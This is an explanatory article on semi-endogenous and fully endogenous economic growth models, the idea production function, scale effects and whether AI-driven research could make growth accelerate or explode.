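# Semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth models, and whether AI-driven research makes progress accelerate

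## How ideas produce growth, and what it means for growth to accelerate

Semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth models are two families of economic theory about why living standards keep rising over the long run. Both attribute the rise to research, because the better ways of doing things that people discover make everyone's work more productive. "Endogenous" means that technology improves because of what people inside the model do, such as how many of them go into research. Older models, of which Robert Solow's from 1956 is the best known, assumed that technology improved at some rate.

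In fully endogenous growth models, of which Paul Romer's from 1990 is the most famous, a constant research effort can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. In semi-endogenous models, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep rising to sustain growth. The difference matters a good deal if AI systems take over the work of researchers, because research effort would suddenly become cheap and plentiful. United States growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles income about every 35 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth. How much, and for how long, depends on the equation that links research to ideas.

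### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of a computer or an hour of a surgeon's time leaves less for everyone else. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use a design, a recipe or a piece of software at the same time. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, compared a design for a new product with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and salts that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Once somebody had worked out the proportions, any number of parents could use them.

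Romer drew out the consequence with an imaginary maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Now suppose the firm had doubled the engineering too, and that 20,000 hours had produced a 30-megabyte drive which the same factories could make. With twice as much of everything, the firm ships three times as much storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. If F(A, X) is the output from a stock of ideas A and a bundle X of rival inputs, then

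F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X), and therefore F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X)

as long as better ideas are worth anything at all.

Income per person behaves differently as a result. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel Prize, points out that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. A country with twice the people needs twice the computers to stay equally well off, but it does not need twice the ideas. The simplest model in Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, makes the point in one line. Output is A^σ times the number of people who make goods, where σ (sigma) measures how much ideas matter to production. If a fixed share s of the population does research, output per person is

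A^σ · (1 − s)

and the size of the population has dropped out. What counts is the total stock of ideas, not ideas per head. More car workers make more cars, but no more cars per worker; more researchers make more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income.

In practice, patents keep some ideas from some users, and people occasionally lose an idea altogether, as happened with Roman concrete. Ideas also cross borders, so the stock of ideas that matters for a country is closer to the world's than to its own. Luxembourg and Singapore, for example, grow partly by using ideas invented elsewhere.

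### The idea production function

The equation that gives the yearly flow of new ideas is the idea production function:

new ideas per year = δ · R^λ · A^φ

A is the existing stock of ideas. R is the research input, meaning the number of researchers or, more broadly, the people and equipment that do research. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the flow of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because two laboratories that reach the same result add only one new idea. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by 41%. A value above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive.

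The two families disagree mostly about the other exponent, φ (phi), which describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier to find, as calculus and the microscope did for a great many later discoveries. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder to find, usually because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If φ is zero, the same team produces the same number of ideas in a year whatever came before.

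Ideas can't be counted directly, so economists usually use total factor productivity, or TFP, which is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. If a country's workers and machines stay the same and it produces 1% more, TFP has risen by 1%. TFP is a rough proxy because it also rises when workers move from badly run firms to well run ones, even if nobody has invented anything.

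What matters for living standards is proportional growth, so the next step is to divide the flow of new ideas by the existing stock:

growth rate of technology = δ · R^λ · A^φ ÷ A = δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1)

Dividing by A to get the growth rate takes 1 off the exponent, so the critical value of φ is 1, not 0. At φ = 0.5, old ideas help researchers, but a constant team still produces slower and slower growth because its output of new ideas rises proportionally less than the stock of existing ones.

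With research input constant, only A changes in the formula, and there are three cases. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves. If φ equals 1, A drops out and growth stays constant. If φ is above 1, growth speeds up. Suppose technology grows at 2% a year today, λ is 1 and research effort never changes. By the time technology has doubled, the growth rate is 2% × 2^(φ−1):

| φ | Growth once technology has doubled | Years to the first doubling | Years to the next doubling |
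|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25% | 117 | 933 |
| 0 | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 2% | 35 | 35 |
| 1.5 | about 2.8% | 29 | 21 |

In his 2021 paper, Jones gets a value of roughly −2 from aggregate US data if λ is 1, so the row for −2 is not an extreme case. Even in that row, technology keeps rising without limit, but more and more slowly.

### Returns to research, and steady growth

For φ below 1, one number sums up how well research pays:

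r = λ / (1 − φ)

The returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), is the percentage by which the level of technology eventually rises after a lasting 1% increase in research input. Suppose technology grows at the same rate in two economies, but one does 1% more research. Under the growth formula, they can grow at the same rate only if the one doing more research has a larger stock of ideas, A. Solving for A shows that it is proportional to R^r, where R is research input. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, r is one third, so 1% more research eventually improves technology by a third of a percent. As φ approaches 1 from below, r grows without limit. At φ = 1 the definition no longer applies, because extra research raises the growth rate itself.

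The same number gives the price of steady growth. A balanced growth path is a long-run state in which every quantity grows at a constant rate, possibly zero. For technology to grow at a constant rate when φ is below 1, research has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means that

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research input

If r is one third, 2% annual growth in technology requires research effort to grow 6% a year, which means doubling roughly every 12 years. Under the usual assumptions, an economy that strays from this path drifts back to it. If technology has got ahead of research effort, for example, new ideas come more slowly until effort catches up. But *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) gives conditions under which the innovation process itself destabilizes the path and causes cycles.

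Notation varies from paper to paper, and sometimes between versions of one paper. The survey by Trammell and Korinek, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), uses φ, while its shortened revision, Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, uses β (beta), where

β = 1 − φ

In that notation the growth rate is δ · R^λ · A^(−β), returns to research are λ/β, and "ideas are getting harder to find" means that β is above zero. Papers use the letter r for different quantities. Some use it for λ/β, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A once AI does all the research. Both cross 1 where λ equals β, but otherwise they generally differ, so an r of 1.5 can mean different things in different papers.

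### Four things that "acceleration" can mean

Growth theorists separate level effects from growth effects. A change has a level effect if it moves income to a higher path that then rises at the old rate, and a growth effect if it permanently changes the rate. Population is the standard test case. Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that a larger population in an idea-based model generally raises either the long-run level of income or its long-run growth rate, depending on the model.

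A one-off jump is a level effect, but it raises growth temporarily. If the economy with λ = 1 and φ = −2 doubles its researchers overnight while on its 2% path, growth rises to 4%, then falls to about 2.8% after ten years and about 2.25% after 25. Eventually it returns to 2%, with technology 26% better than it would have been. Education also has a level effect. If every year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and all researchers get 20 years of it, their productivity is higher by a fixed multiple. A series of such jumps can look like a steady trend for a very long time. By the accounting in Jones's 2021 paper, rising education, less misallocation of resources and more intensive research produced over 80% of US growth since 1950, and each of these has a limit.

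**A higher constant rate** is a growth effect. The Industrial Revolution was one, since it took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. The simplest model in which policy can raise the growth rate is the AK model, where output is proportional to the capital stock. Suppose each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year and 6% of capital wears out. An economy that invests 20% of its output grows at 0.4 × 20% − 6% = 2%. If it invests 25%, it grows at 4% for as long as it keeps investing that much. Over a long enough period, even a small growth effect outweighs a large one-time gain. Raising growth from 2% to 2.5% overtakes the 26% gain from doubling researchers after about 46 years.

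In the milder of two kinds of explosive growth, the growth rate **rises without bound** but is finite on every date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion. It happens, for example, when φ = 1 and the research workforce never stops growing. If λ is also 1 and the workforce grows by 1% a year, a 2% growth rate becomes 4% after 70 years and 8% after 140.

In a Type II explosion, or hyperbolic growth, technology reaches **infinity at a finite date**. The idea production function gives this result for any φ above 1. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the first four doublings take 29, 21, 15 and 10 years, each about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The endless series of doublings takes 100 years in total, so technology in the equation reaches infinity at that date.

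Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out growth reaching infinity at a finite date, and rules out eternal exponential growth as well. The debatable claim is that growth might follow such a curve until something like land or energy runs short. Ord reads the date as the latest point by which some force missing from the model must have taken over. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity, using the case of AI systems that build their successors. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount. A vertical asymptote therefore requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

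In practice, how far the economy or technology advances may matter more than the exact type of growth curve it follows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. This could happen without technology or output approaching infinity, and it could stop soon afterwards.

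### Growing inputs or a self-sustaining process

A rising growth rate can come from two different sources, and the growth curve alone does not show which. One is a research input that somebody keeps increasing from outside. With φ below 1, growth can speed up for decades if the research workforce expands faster and faster, but it fades once the workforce stops growing. If φ equals 1, a growing workforce raises the growth rate, which then stays at the level it has reached when the workforce stops growing.

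Self-sustaining acceleration is a growth rate that rises as technology improves, with all outside inputs held fixed. In the plain idea production function, it needs φ above 1. Human researchers are an outside input, since better ideas do not by themselves produce more researchers, but AI researchers may not be. If better software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers, R rises with A even though nobody has added a person or a machine, and growth can sustain itself even with φ below 1. Whether it does depends on r, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research rises by 1%, because each 1% improvement in technology also supplies 1% more research. For fully automated AI research, Chan and colleagues put the threshold at 1. Below it progress fades, at exactly 1 it continues at the same pace, and above it progress accelerates for as long as r stays above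 1.

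## The semi-endogenous view: ideas get harder to find

Romer's 1990 model, like others of its time, sets φ at exactly 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. By 1995, rich countries had increased their number of researchers several-fold without growing any faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) kept Romer's assumption that firms do research for profit but let φ be less than 1, which produces the semi-endogenous model.

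### More researchers, but no faster growth

The figures come from a companion paper, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995). The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million about four decades later. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, and the numbers also rose steeply in France and Germany. Research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose similarly. But TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it drifted downwards in France and Japan. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, a fivefold increase would have raised annual technology growth from 1% to 5%.

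To offset the exponential growth in research effort, another force holding growth down would also have had to grow exponentially, and Jones could not think of a plausible candidate. Because ideas cross borders, it may be wrong to count only one country's researchers, but the total across the four countries rose too, since the number rose in each of them.

The evidence is weaker on measurement, because official statistics leave out a lot of inventive work, such as the effort of starting a new kind of firm. In the 2021 paper, Jones allows that research intensity might not have risen if it were measured properly. The same figures also fit later fully endogenous models, in which a larger research workforce spreads over more products. So they are strong evidence against the 1990 models, but they don't by themselves show that φ is below 1.

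### Why long-run growth depends on population

The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps from the growth formula, written here as a fraction:

growth rate of technology = δ · R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. When research input R grows at some rate, R^λ grows at λ times that rate. In the same way, A^(1−φ) grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

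(1 − φ) × growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers

Researchers can increase faster than the population only while they make up a rising share of it, and that share cannot pass 100%. In the long run, then, the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, n, and

long-run growth rate of technology = λn / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1 and a population that grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year if φ is 0.5 and by a third of a percent if φ is −2. If the population stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because profit-seeking research inside the model produces the growth, while population growth, which usually comes from outside the model, sets the long-run rate.

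The share of people who do research appears nowhere in the formula. It does affect how rich the economy is. Solving the same equation for A, and putting the result into the formula for output per person from the first section, gives

income per person = constant × (1 − s) × (s·L)^γ, where γ = σ·λ / (1 − φ)

Here s is the share of people in research, L is the population, and γ (gamma) combines the returns to research with the importance of ideas in production. If γ is one third, the value Jones used in 2021, a subsidy that raises the research share from 1% to 2% has much the same effect as the overnight doubling of researchers described earlier. Income ends up about 25% higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate.

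To keep growth above the long-run rate, a government would have to keep raising the research share. With γ at one third, income per person is highest when a quarter of the population does research, and getting there from 1% would multiply income by about 2.2, a large but limited gain. One way policy can change the long-run rate, as Jones noted in 1998, is by changing how many children people have.

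"Temporary" can mean a very long time, however. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%, assuming that the research share stays fixed:

| φ | Years, if growth starts at 2% | Years, if growth starts at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 203 | 112 |
| 0 | 41 | 22 |
| −2 | 14 | 7 |
| −4 | 8 | 4 |

If φ is 0.8, two centuries of data might not be enough to distinguish a semi-endogenous economy from a fully endogenous one. The policy conclusion also changes in practice, because a subsidy that speeds up growth for 200 years is still valuable even if growth eventually returns to its long-run rate. With Jones's value for the whole US economy, about −2, that return is much faster.

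Data on investment in buildings and equipment offer some indirect support for level effects. In the AK model, a higher investment rate raises growth permanently, but Jones estimated from data on rich countries since 1950 that the effect lasts eight to ten years at most. Raising the investment rate by one percentage point eventually made output per person only about 1% higher. Because this evidence concerns investment rather than research, we can learn little about φ from it.

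### Two explanations of why ideas get harder to find

Nothing so far explains why φ should be low. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant in the United States while research employment grew sixfold over four decades. He models research as a search in which each attempt is a random draw from a range of possible production techniques. A draw is useful only if it beats the best technique found so far for making a given good, so fewer draws succeed as the best technique improves.

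Suppose that every time the best technique becomes twice as good, the chance that an attempt beats it falls by a factor of eight. Researchers then need eight times as many attempts for each breakthrough. If the techniques follow a Pareto distribution, a successful attempt still beats the old record by the same average percentage, 50% in this example. A steady number of breakthroughs a year therefore gives steady growth, but research must grow exponentially to keep that number steady. In the notation of the idea production function, the example has λ = 1 and φ = −2.

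In the working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, firms keep paying for more research per breakthrough because the economy keeps growing. A patent on a 5% improvement is worth more in a larger market, so firms are willing to spend more to get one.

Steady growth here depends on the Pareto distribution's thick tail. In a distribution with a thinner tail, such as that of people's heights, extreme values become rare so quickly that growth would fade even if research rose exponentially. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, an annotated list of publications, Jones describes a solution from a 2023 paper. If new ideas combine old ones, the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations, and 20 allow about a million. When the number of draws grows this fast, thin-tailed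 distributions also produce steady exponential growth.

Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, set out to explain the same combination of rising research employment, flat patenting and steady growth. In a comment on the paper, Li (1998) sums up its main idea as research becoming harder over time. Segerstrom started from a "quality ladder" model, in which each innovation, or step, improves a product by a fixed percentage. If each step makes a product 10% better and difficulty rises with the cube of quality, each step takes a third more research than the one before. After seven steps the product is nearly twice as good, and the next step takes more than seven times as much research as the first.

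Kortum derives the rising difficulty of finding ideas from a model of research as random search, whereas Segerstrom assumes it. Both reach essentially the same idea production function, so economists cannot tell from economy-wide data which of them is right. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors later looked for rising difficulty within individual technologies.

### Where American growth has come from

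If population growth drives long-run growth, it might seem that population growth must explain most of the growth so far. Jones finds that it explains rather little. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, which the 2021 paper divides up roughly as follows:

| Source | Percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
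| Less misallocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| A larger workforce, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Population growth accounts for about a sixth of the total, which Jones rounds to "around 20 percent". Every other source in the table has a limit, most clearly education. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14. The number has since stopped rising, and it can't rise indefinitely because lifetimes are finite.

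The figure for misallocation rests mainly on the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men; by 2010, 62% were. As employers and professional schools discriminated less, talented people moved into jobs that suited them better. That source of growth runs out once everybody is in the right job. The share of workers doing research has more room to grow. According to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002), it tripled between 1950 and 1993, but only to a little over 0.75% of American workers.

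The split between the last two sources in the table is the least certain part. After subtracting everything else, Jones has 1 percentage point left for new ideas. If γ is one third and the workforce grows by 1% a year, population growth accounts for a third of a point and a rising research share accounts for the rest. If γ were one half, each would account for half a point, and if γ were 1, population growth would account for all of it. Jones calls the calculation "back of the envelope" and says that other values of γ are possible. The accounting therefore shows how a semi-endogenous economy could have grown by 2% a year, but it is not a separate test of the theory.

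### Why growth could be steady for so long

American growth has been remarkably steady, although growth from temporary sources ought to be uneven. Jones showed this steadiness in 1995. If an economist in 1929 had drawn a straight line through the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987, the forecast for 1987 would have been off by only about 5%, despite the Depression, a world war and a great increase in schooling and research. Average growth was 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987.

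In the semi-endogenous view, a steady rise in research and education can look like a balanced growth path. In the 2021 accounting, the research share grows by 2% a year and the workforce by 1%, so technology grows by one third of their combined 3%, or 1% a year. Growth stays at that rate, three times what population growth alone could support, as long as the research share keeps rising by 2% a year. No one could tell from the growth figures that the rate depended on this increase until the share stopped rising.

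For that to hold for 150 years, the temporary sources have to add up to about the same amount in every generation. This is awkward for Jones, whose 1995 case against the older models was that they needed "some astonishing coincidence" to keep growth flat. The semi-endogenous view also needs a coincidence, though a milder one, since steady increases in a few variables are enough. The accounting also starts only around 1950, so it doesn't explain why growth was nearly as fast before then. However, the evidence for steady growth is less precise than the 1929 forecast makes it look. Annual growth varies so much that when Jones compared average growth before 1929 with average growth after 1950, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The underlying rate could therefore have changed substantially.

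Steady growth also requires the economy to settle on its steady-growth path. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, knowledge becomes obsolete over time, and a large existing stock can make new discoveries much harder. If the stock rises above its path, discovery can become so difficult that new ideas no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock then falls below the path, discovery becomes easy again, and new ideas push the stock back above it. These swings between high and low innovation die out if a large stock makes discovery moderately harder, but they can continue indefinitely if it makes discovery extremely hard.

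A larger stock of knowledge also has an opposite effect in this model, because it raises output, which funds more research. A negative φ is therefore not enough to cause cycles, since the direct effect has to outweigh the extra funding by a wide margin. The cycles also depend on obsolescence and on a delay between earning the money and getting the ideas, neither of which is in the plain idea production function. The paper's proof that cycles exist covers only a special case, and the parameter values in its simulations were chosen as a stress test, not to match a real economy. The result is a warning about what very strong diminishing returns could do, but it is not evidence that they have caused any actual slump.

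### Slower growth, and a shrinking population

Once the temporary sources of growth have run out, only population growth is left to sustain growth in income per person. With γ at one third and population growing 1% a year, Jones calculates that income per person will grow about 0.3% a year in the long run, compared with 2% in the recent past. At 0.3%, incomes take more than two centuries to double.

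The forecast has no date, and the research share could keep rising for a long time. If it started at 0.75% of the workforce and grew by 2% a year, it would take about 175 years to reach 25%. The more immediate concern is that research effort is already growing more slowly. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If those lower rates became permanent, long-run growth would fall by the same proportion, roughly a third. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones is unsure how much Chinese research advances the frontier rather than catching up with it.

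The world also has plenty of unused talent, since only one or two people in every thousand do research. If the development of China, India and other countries tripled the number of researchers, the level of technology would eventually be 44% higher, and a sevenfold increase would make it 91% higher. Jones estimates that this could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors as recently as 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add as much as another 0.3 points. These are also level effects, so they would postpone the slowdown without preventing it. Machines that do the work of researchers could have a larger effect, because research effort would no longer depend on the number of people.

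The population itself may start to shrink. In the years from 2015 to 2020, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. Suppose that the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage η (eta) every year. The stock of ideas then approaches a limit:

final stock ÷ today's stock = (1 + (1 − φ)·g / (λη))^(1/(1−φ))

where g is today's growth rate of technology. If technology grows by 1% a year today, researchers decline by 1% a year, λ is 1 and φ is −2, technology ends up 59% better than it is now and never improves any further. The reason is that a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year only has about 100 more years' worth of today's research left in it, however long it lasts. Jones calls this outcome one in which "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". Even a society that wants to choose the best birth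 rate can end up there if it acts too late.

Technology still stops improving if φ is 1, although under the same assumptions it ends up 2.7 times as good as it is today instead of 1.6 times.

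## The fully endogenous view: constant research effort sustains constant growth

Fully endogenous models set φ to exactly 1, as Romer (1990), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1991), and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) did. Jones's figures on research employment contradicted these early models' prediction that more researchers mean faster growth. Several economists then developed second-wave models, which drop that prediction but keep φ at 1.

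### Why Romer set φ at 1

Romer compares two engineers with the same schooling, one working today and one a century ago. Today's engineer gets more done because she can draw on the design problems others solved in between. That is a good argument that φ is positive, but φ = 1 is a much stronger claim. It means that an engineer's output of new designs doubles whenever the stock of ideas doubles.

Romer chose this assumption partly because it made the mathematics easier and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of his model, and he thought data would have to settle whether opportunities are running out. He wanted to explain why technology grows faster in some conditions than in others, and he thought that what happens in the far future, when technology is vastly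 better, matters little for that question.

The assumption also keeps people in research. An inventor in Romer's model gets a patent on a new machine. Nobody else may make the machine, but anyone may study the patent and use what they learn to design a different one. The inventor therefore earns a profit from the machine but nothing from the help it gives later inventors. Competition among buyers pushes the price of a patent up to the present value of its future profits, and people move into research until it pays as well as production work.

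When technology doubles, production workers produce twice as much, so their wages double. With φ = 1, researchers also produce twice as many designs, so research pay keeps up with wages elsewhere and the same share of people stays in research. If φ were below 1, research pay would fall behind, people would leave research, and growth would slow. Young (1998) criticizes Jones's version on these grounds, arguing that it removes the scale effect only by removing long-run growth. His criticism holds only if the population is constant.

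### How policy changes the growth rate

Aghion and Howitt's textbook chapter *Product Variety* (2008) solves a simple version of Romer's model in which labour is the only research input. The growth rate comes out as

growth rate = (α·δ·L − ρ) ÷ (α + ε)

where L is the workforce and δ is the productivity of research. The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when products replace one another more easily. People's impatience is ρ (rho), and ε (epsilon) is their dislike of uneven consumption over time.

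Suppose α is 0.5, ε is 1 and ρ is 2%, and that technology would grow by 10% a year if everyone did research. A fifth of the workforce then does research, far more than in any real economy, and growth is 2% a year. If the government starts paying a fifth of researchers' wages, using a tax that does not otherwise change behaviour, growth rises to 2.6% and stays there, whereas in a semi-endogenous economy the rise would be temporary.

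Romer gives two reasons why markets do too little research without such help. Inventors earn nothing from what later inventors learn from them, and because they sell their machines above cost, they capture only part of the value to users. Unlike research subsidies, subsidies for buying machines do not speed up growth in Romer's model. They make new designs more profitable but also raise the wage that skilled people can earn in production, and the two effects cancel exactly. He warns that they would not cancel exactly if the equations were slightly different. A lower interest rate reliably speeds up growth, because the costs of research come now and the profits come later.

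In Romer's model, innovation adds new products and no product ever becomes obsolete. In Grossman and Helpman's *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (working paper 1989, published 1991), firms improve existing products instead. Each product improves at its own irregular pace, but across a very large number of products the irregularities average out and the economy grows at a constant rate. Aghion and Howitt (1992) build a similar model and emphasise that each improvement destroys the profits of the product it replaces. In both of these quality-improvement models, φ = 1 means that a given research effort has the same chance of improving a product by, say, 10%, however good the product already is.

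### The scale effect

The trouble with these models is easiest to see in the growth formula. With λ and φ both at 1 and a share s of the population L in research,

growth rate of technology = δ·s·L

so a country with twice the people grows twice as fast. In the numerical example above, doubling the workforce raises growth from 2% to 5.3%, which is more than double, because a larger market also draws a larger share of people into research. Romer thought that what counted was the total amount of education and training, not the number of people, so China and India would not grow fast merely by being large. Opening borders would help, though, because two identical countries that merged their markets would grow faster than either did alone.

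Aghion and Howitt recall that economists at first counted this in the models' favour. It had some historical support, as Michael Kremer found that, going back about a million years, the population generally grew faster the larger it was, as one would expect if more people meant more ideas. But Jones points out that Kremer's evidence also fits a φ below 1.

### Spreading research over more products

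In 1935, Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who had studied the history of merchant ships, remarked that inventors tend to solve the same problem in several different ways at about the same time. He found 20 mechanisms in a 1901 book that did the same job as James Watt's guide for a piston rod, and 18 radically different methods of contraception in another book. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, used this observation to explain why a larger economy's extra researchers don't make any product improve faster. They work on more products, so each product gets the same amount of research as before. Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Howitt published models with the same result in 1998 and 1999.

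To see how population drops out, let B be the number of products, or product lines. Each line has s·L/B researchers, and its efficiency grows in proportion to that number:

growth rate of efficiency = δ·s·L ÷ B

New firms enter as long as there is a profit to be made, and setting up a firm takes a certain amount of labour. Twice as many people buy twice as much and so can support twice as many firms, each of the old size. If there are m people for every product, then L/B = m and

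growth rate of efficiency = δ·s·m

The population L no longer appears. Moving a larger share s of people into improving products still raises the growth rate permanently.

A growing population does still help, because people benefit from having more products to choose from. If doubling the number of products raises living standards by a factor of 2^v with the same total labour, and the population grows at rate n, then

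growth rate of income per person = v·n + δ·s·m

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, fit a recent model of this family to American data, treating each business establishment as one product. With about 18 workers per establishment, v equal to one third, and population growth of 1% a year, variety adds about 0.33 percentage points to annual growth and better products add 1.67, for a total of 2%. If the population stopped growing, income per person would still grow by 1.78% a year. The economy would lose the gain from variety, but there would also be fewer newcomers, which start out below average and pull the average down.

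### Which policies still work

The second-wave models keep the idea that policy can change the growth rate, but not every research subsidy does so. In Young's model, a firm chooses how much to improve the next version of its product. Raising quality by 1% raises its sales by a percentage that depends only on how easily customers switch between products, and raises its costs by a percentage that depends only on the size of the improvement it is attempting. The firm chooses the improvement at which the two percentages are equal, so the size of the market doesn't affect its choice. Opening to trade, or a subsidy that cuts the cost of all innovation by the same proportion, therefore brings in more firms and products but doesn't make any product improve faster. People benefit from the greater variety, but the growth rate stays the same.

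Aghion and colleagues get a similar result. A 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by about half a percentage point. A 10% subsidy for creating new products lowers it by 0.43 points, since the extra competition reduces the profits that pay for improvements. Subsidising both kinds of research equally leaves growth unchanged. They describe these figures as illustrations, and the model leaves out anything that other firms might learn from a subsidised invention. Still, a government would need to tell the two kinds of research apart, which is hard when the same firm does both.

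### How exact the proportions have to be

Jones objected in 1999 that these models need two exact coincidences. Suppose the number of product lines is proportional to L^κ, where κ (kappa) is 1 if lines grow exactly in step with the population. With any value of φ, and λ still at 1,

growth rate of efficiency = δ·s·L^(1−κ) ÷ A^(1−φ)

In a growing population, this rate settles at a constant level that policy can change only if κ and φ are both exactly 1:

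| | Lines grow more slowly than population (κ below 1) | Lines grow in step (κ = 1) | Lines grow faster (κ above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ below 1 | Growth ends up tied to population growth | Growth ends up tied to population growth | Growth ends up tied to population growth |
| φ = 1 | Growth keeps rising | Constant growth, which policy can change | Growth ends up tied to population growth |
| φ above 1 | Explosive growth | Explosive growth | Either of these, depending on the values |

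If κ is slightly below 1, each line slowly gains researchers and the scale effect returns, while if κ is slightly above 1, each line slowly loses researchers until only the gain from variety is left. Jones adds that one natural way to get κ = 1 is for the number of new products each year to depend on the number of people but not on the number of existing products. If existing products made it even a little easier to think of new ones, κ would exceed 1.

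How much this matters depends on the time horizon. If κ is 0.9, φ is 1, efficiency initially grows by 2% a year and the population grows by 1%, efficiency growth rises to only 2.2% after a century. At κ = 0.5 it would rise to 3.3%, which economists would surely have noticed. So the models can be roughly right for a hundred years without the exact equality, and Jones accepts that values close to 1 would fit the data about as well as 1 itself. But without the exact equality, the models cannot support a claim about growth forever.

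Defenders reply that semi-endogenous models also need an exactly linear equation, for population. Jones assumes that the population L grows at a constant rate n, so its yearly increase has to be exactly proportional to L. If the increase were proportional to L^0.9, the population growth rate would fall as the population rose, halving by the time the population was a thousand times larger, and long-run economic growth would fade with it. If the increase were proportional to L^1.1, a population growing by 1% a year today would become infinite in a thousand years. Any model in which something grows exponentially forever contains an exactly linear equation.

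The reply is correct, but the assumption is easier to defend for people than for ideas. Twice as many families have twice as many children if each family behaves as before. No comparable argument shows that twice as many ideas should make each researcher exactly twice as productive. The argument about families doesn't guarantee a positive n, and birth rates in rich countries are now too low for that. A similar argument supports κ = 1, because twice as many people can support twice as many firms. The hardest assumption to justify is therefore φ = 1 within each product line.

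In 2018, Peretto tried to remove the need for an exact parameter value. In his model, research on a fixed set of products would make growth accelerate. But accelerating progress also makes firms more profitable, and the profits attract new products, which spread research more thinly until growth is steady. This works over a whole range of parameter values. Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey of growth and AI with Korinek as well as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks this solves the exactness problem but makes a different problem worse.

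### The hundredfold gain that nobody collected

In a second-wave model, research effort per product sets how fast each product improves. A country could therefore speed up growth by making fewer products and assigning the same researchers to those that remain. People would miss the variety, but the standard models assume that a large enough quantity of the old products can make up for the lack of new ones.

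In the American figures above, v is one third and products improve by 1.67% a year. If that improvement is proportional to the number of researchers per product, halving the number of products immediately lowers income by 21% but doubles the rate of improvement to 3.33%. Income catches up with its original path after about 14 years and is ahead from then on. Halving the number again at that point lowers income by another 21%, but that loss takes only seven years to make up, and the next takes three and a half. Each round leaves income 26% higher than when the round began. Infinitely many rounds fit into 28 years, so income becomes infinite by then. Halving the number of products at shorter intervals could make this happen arbitrarily soon.

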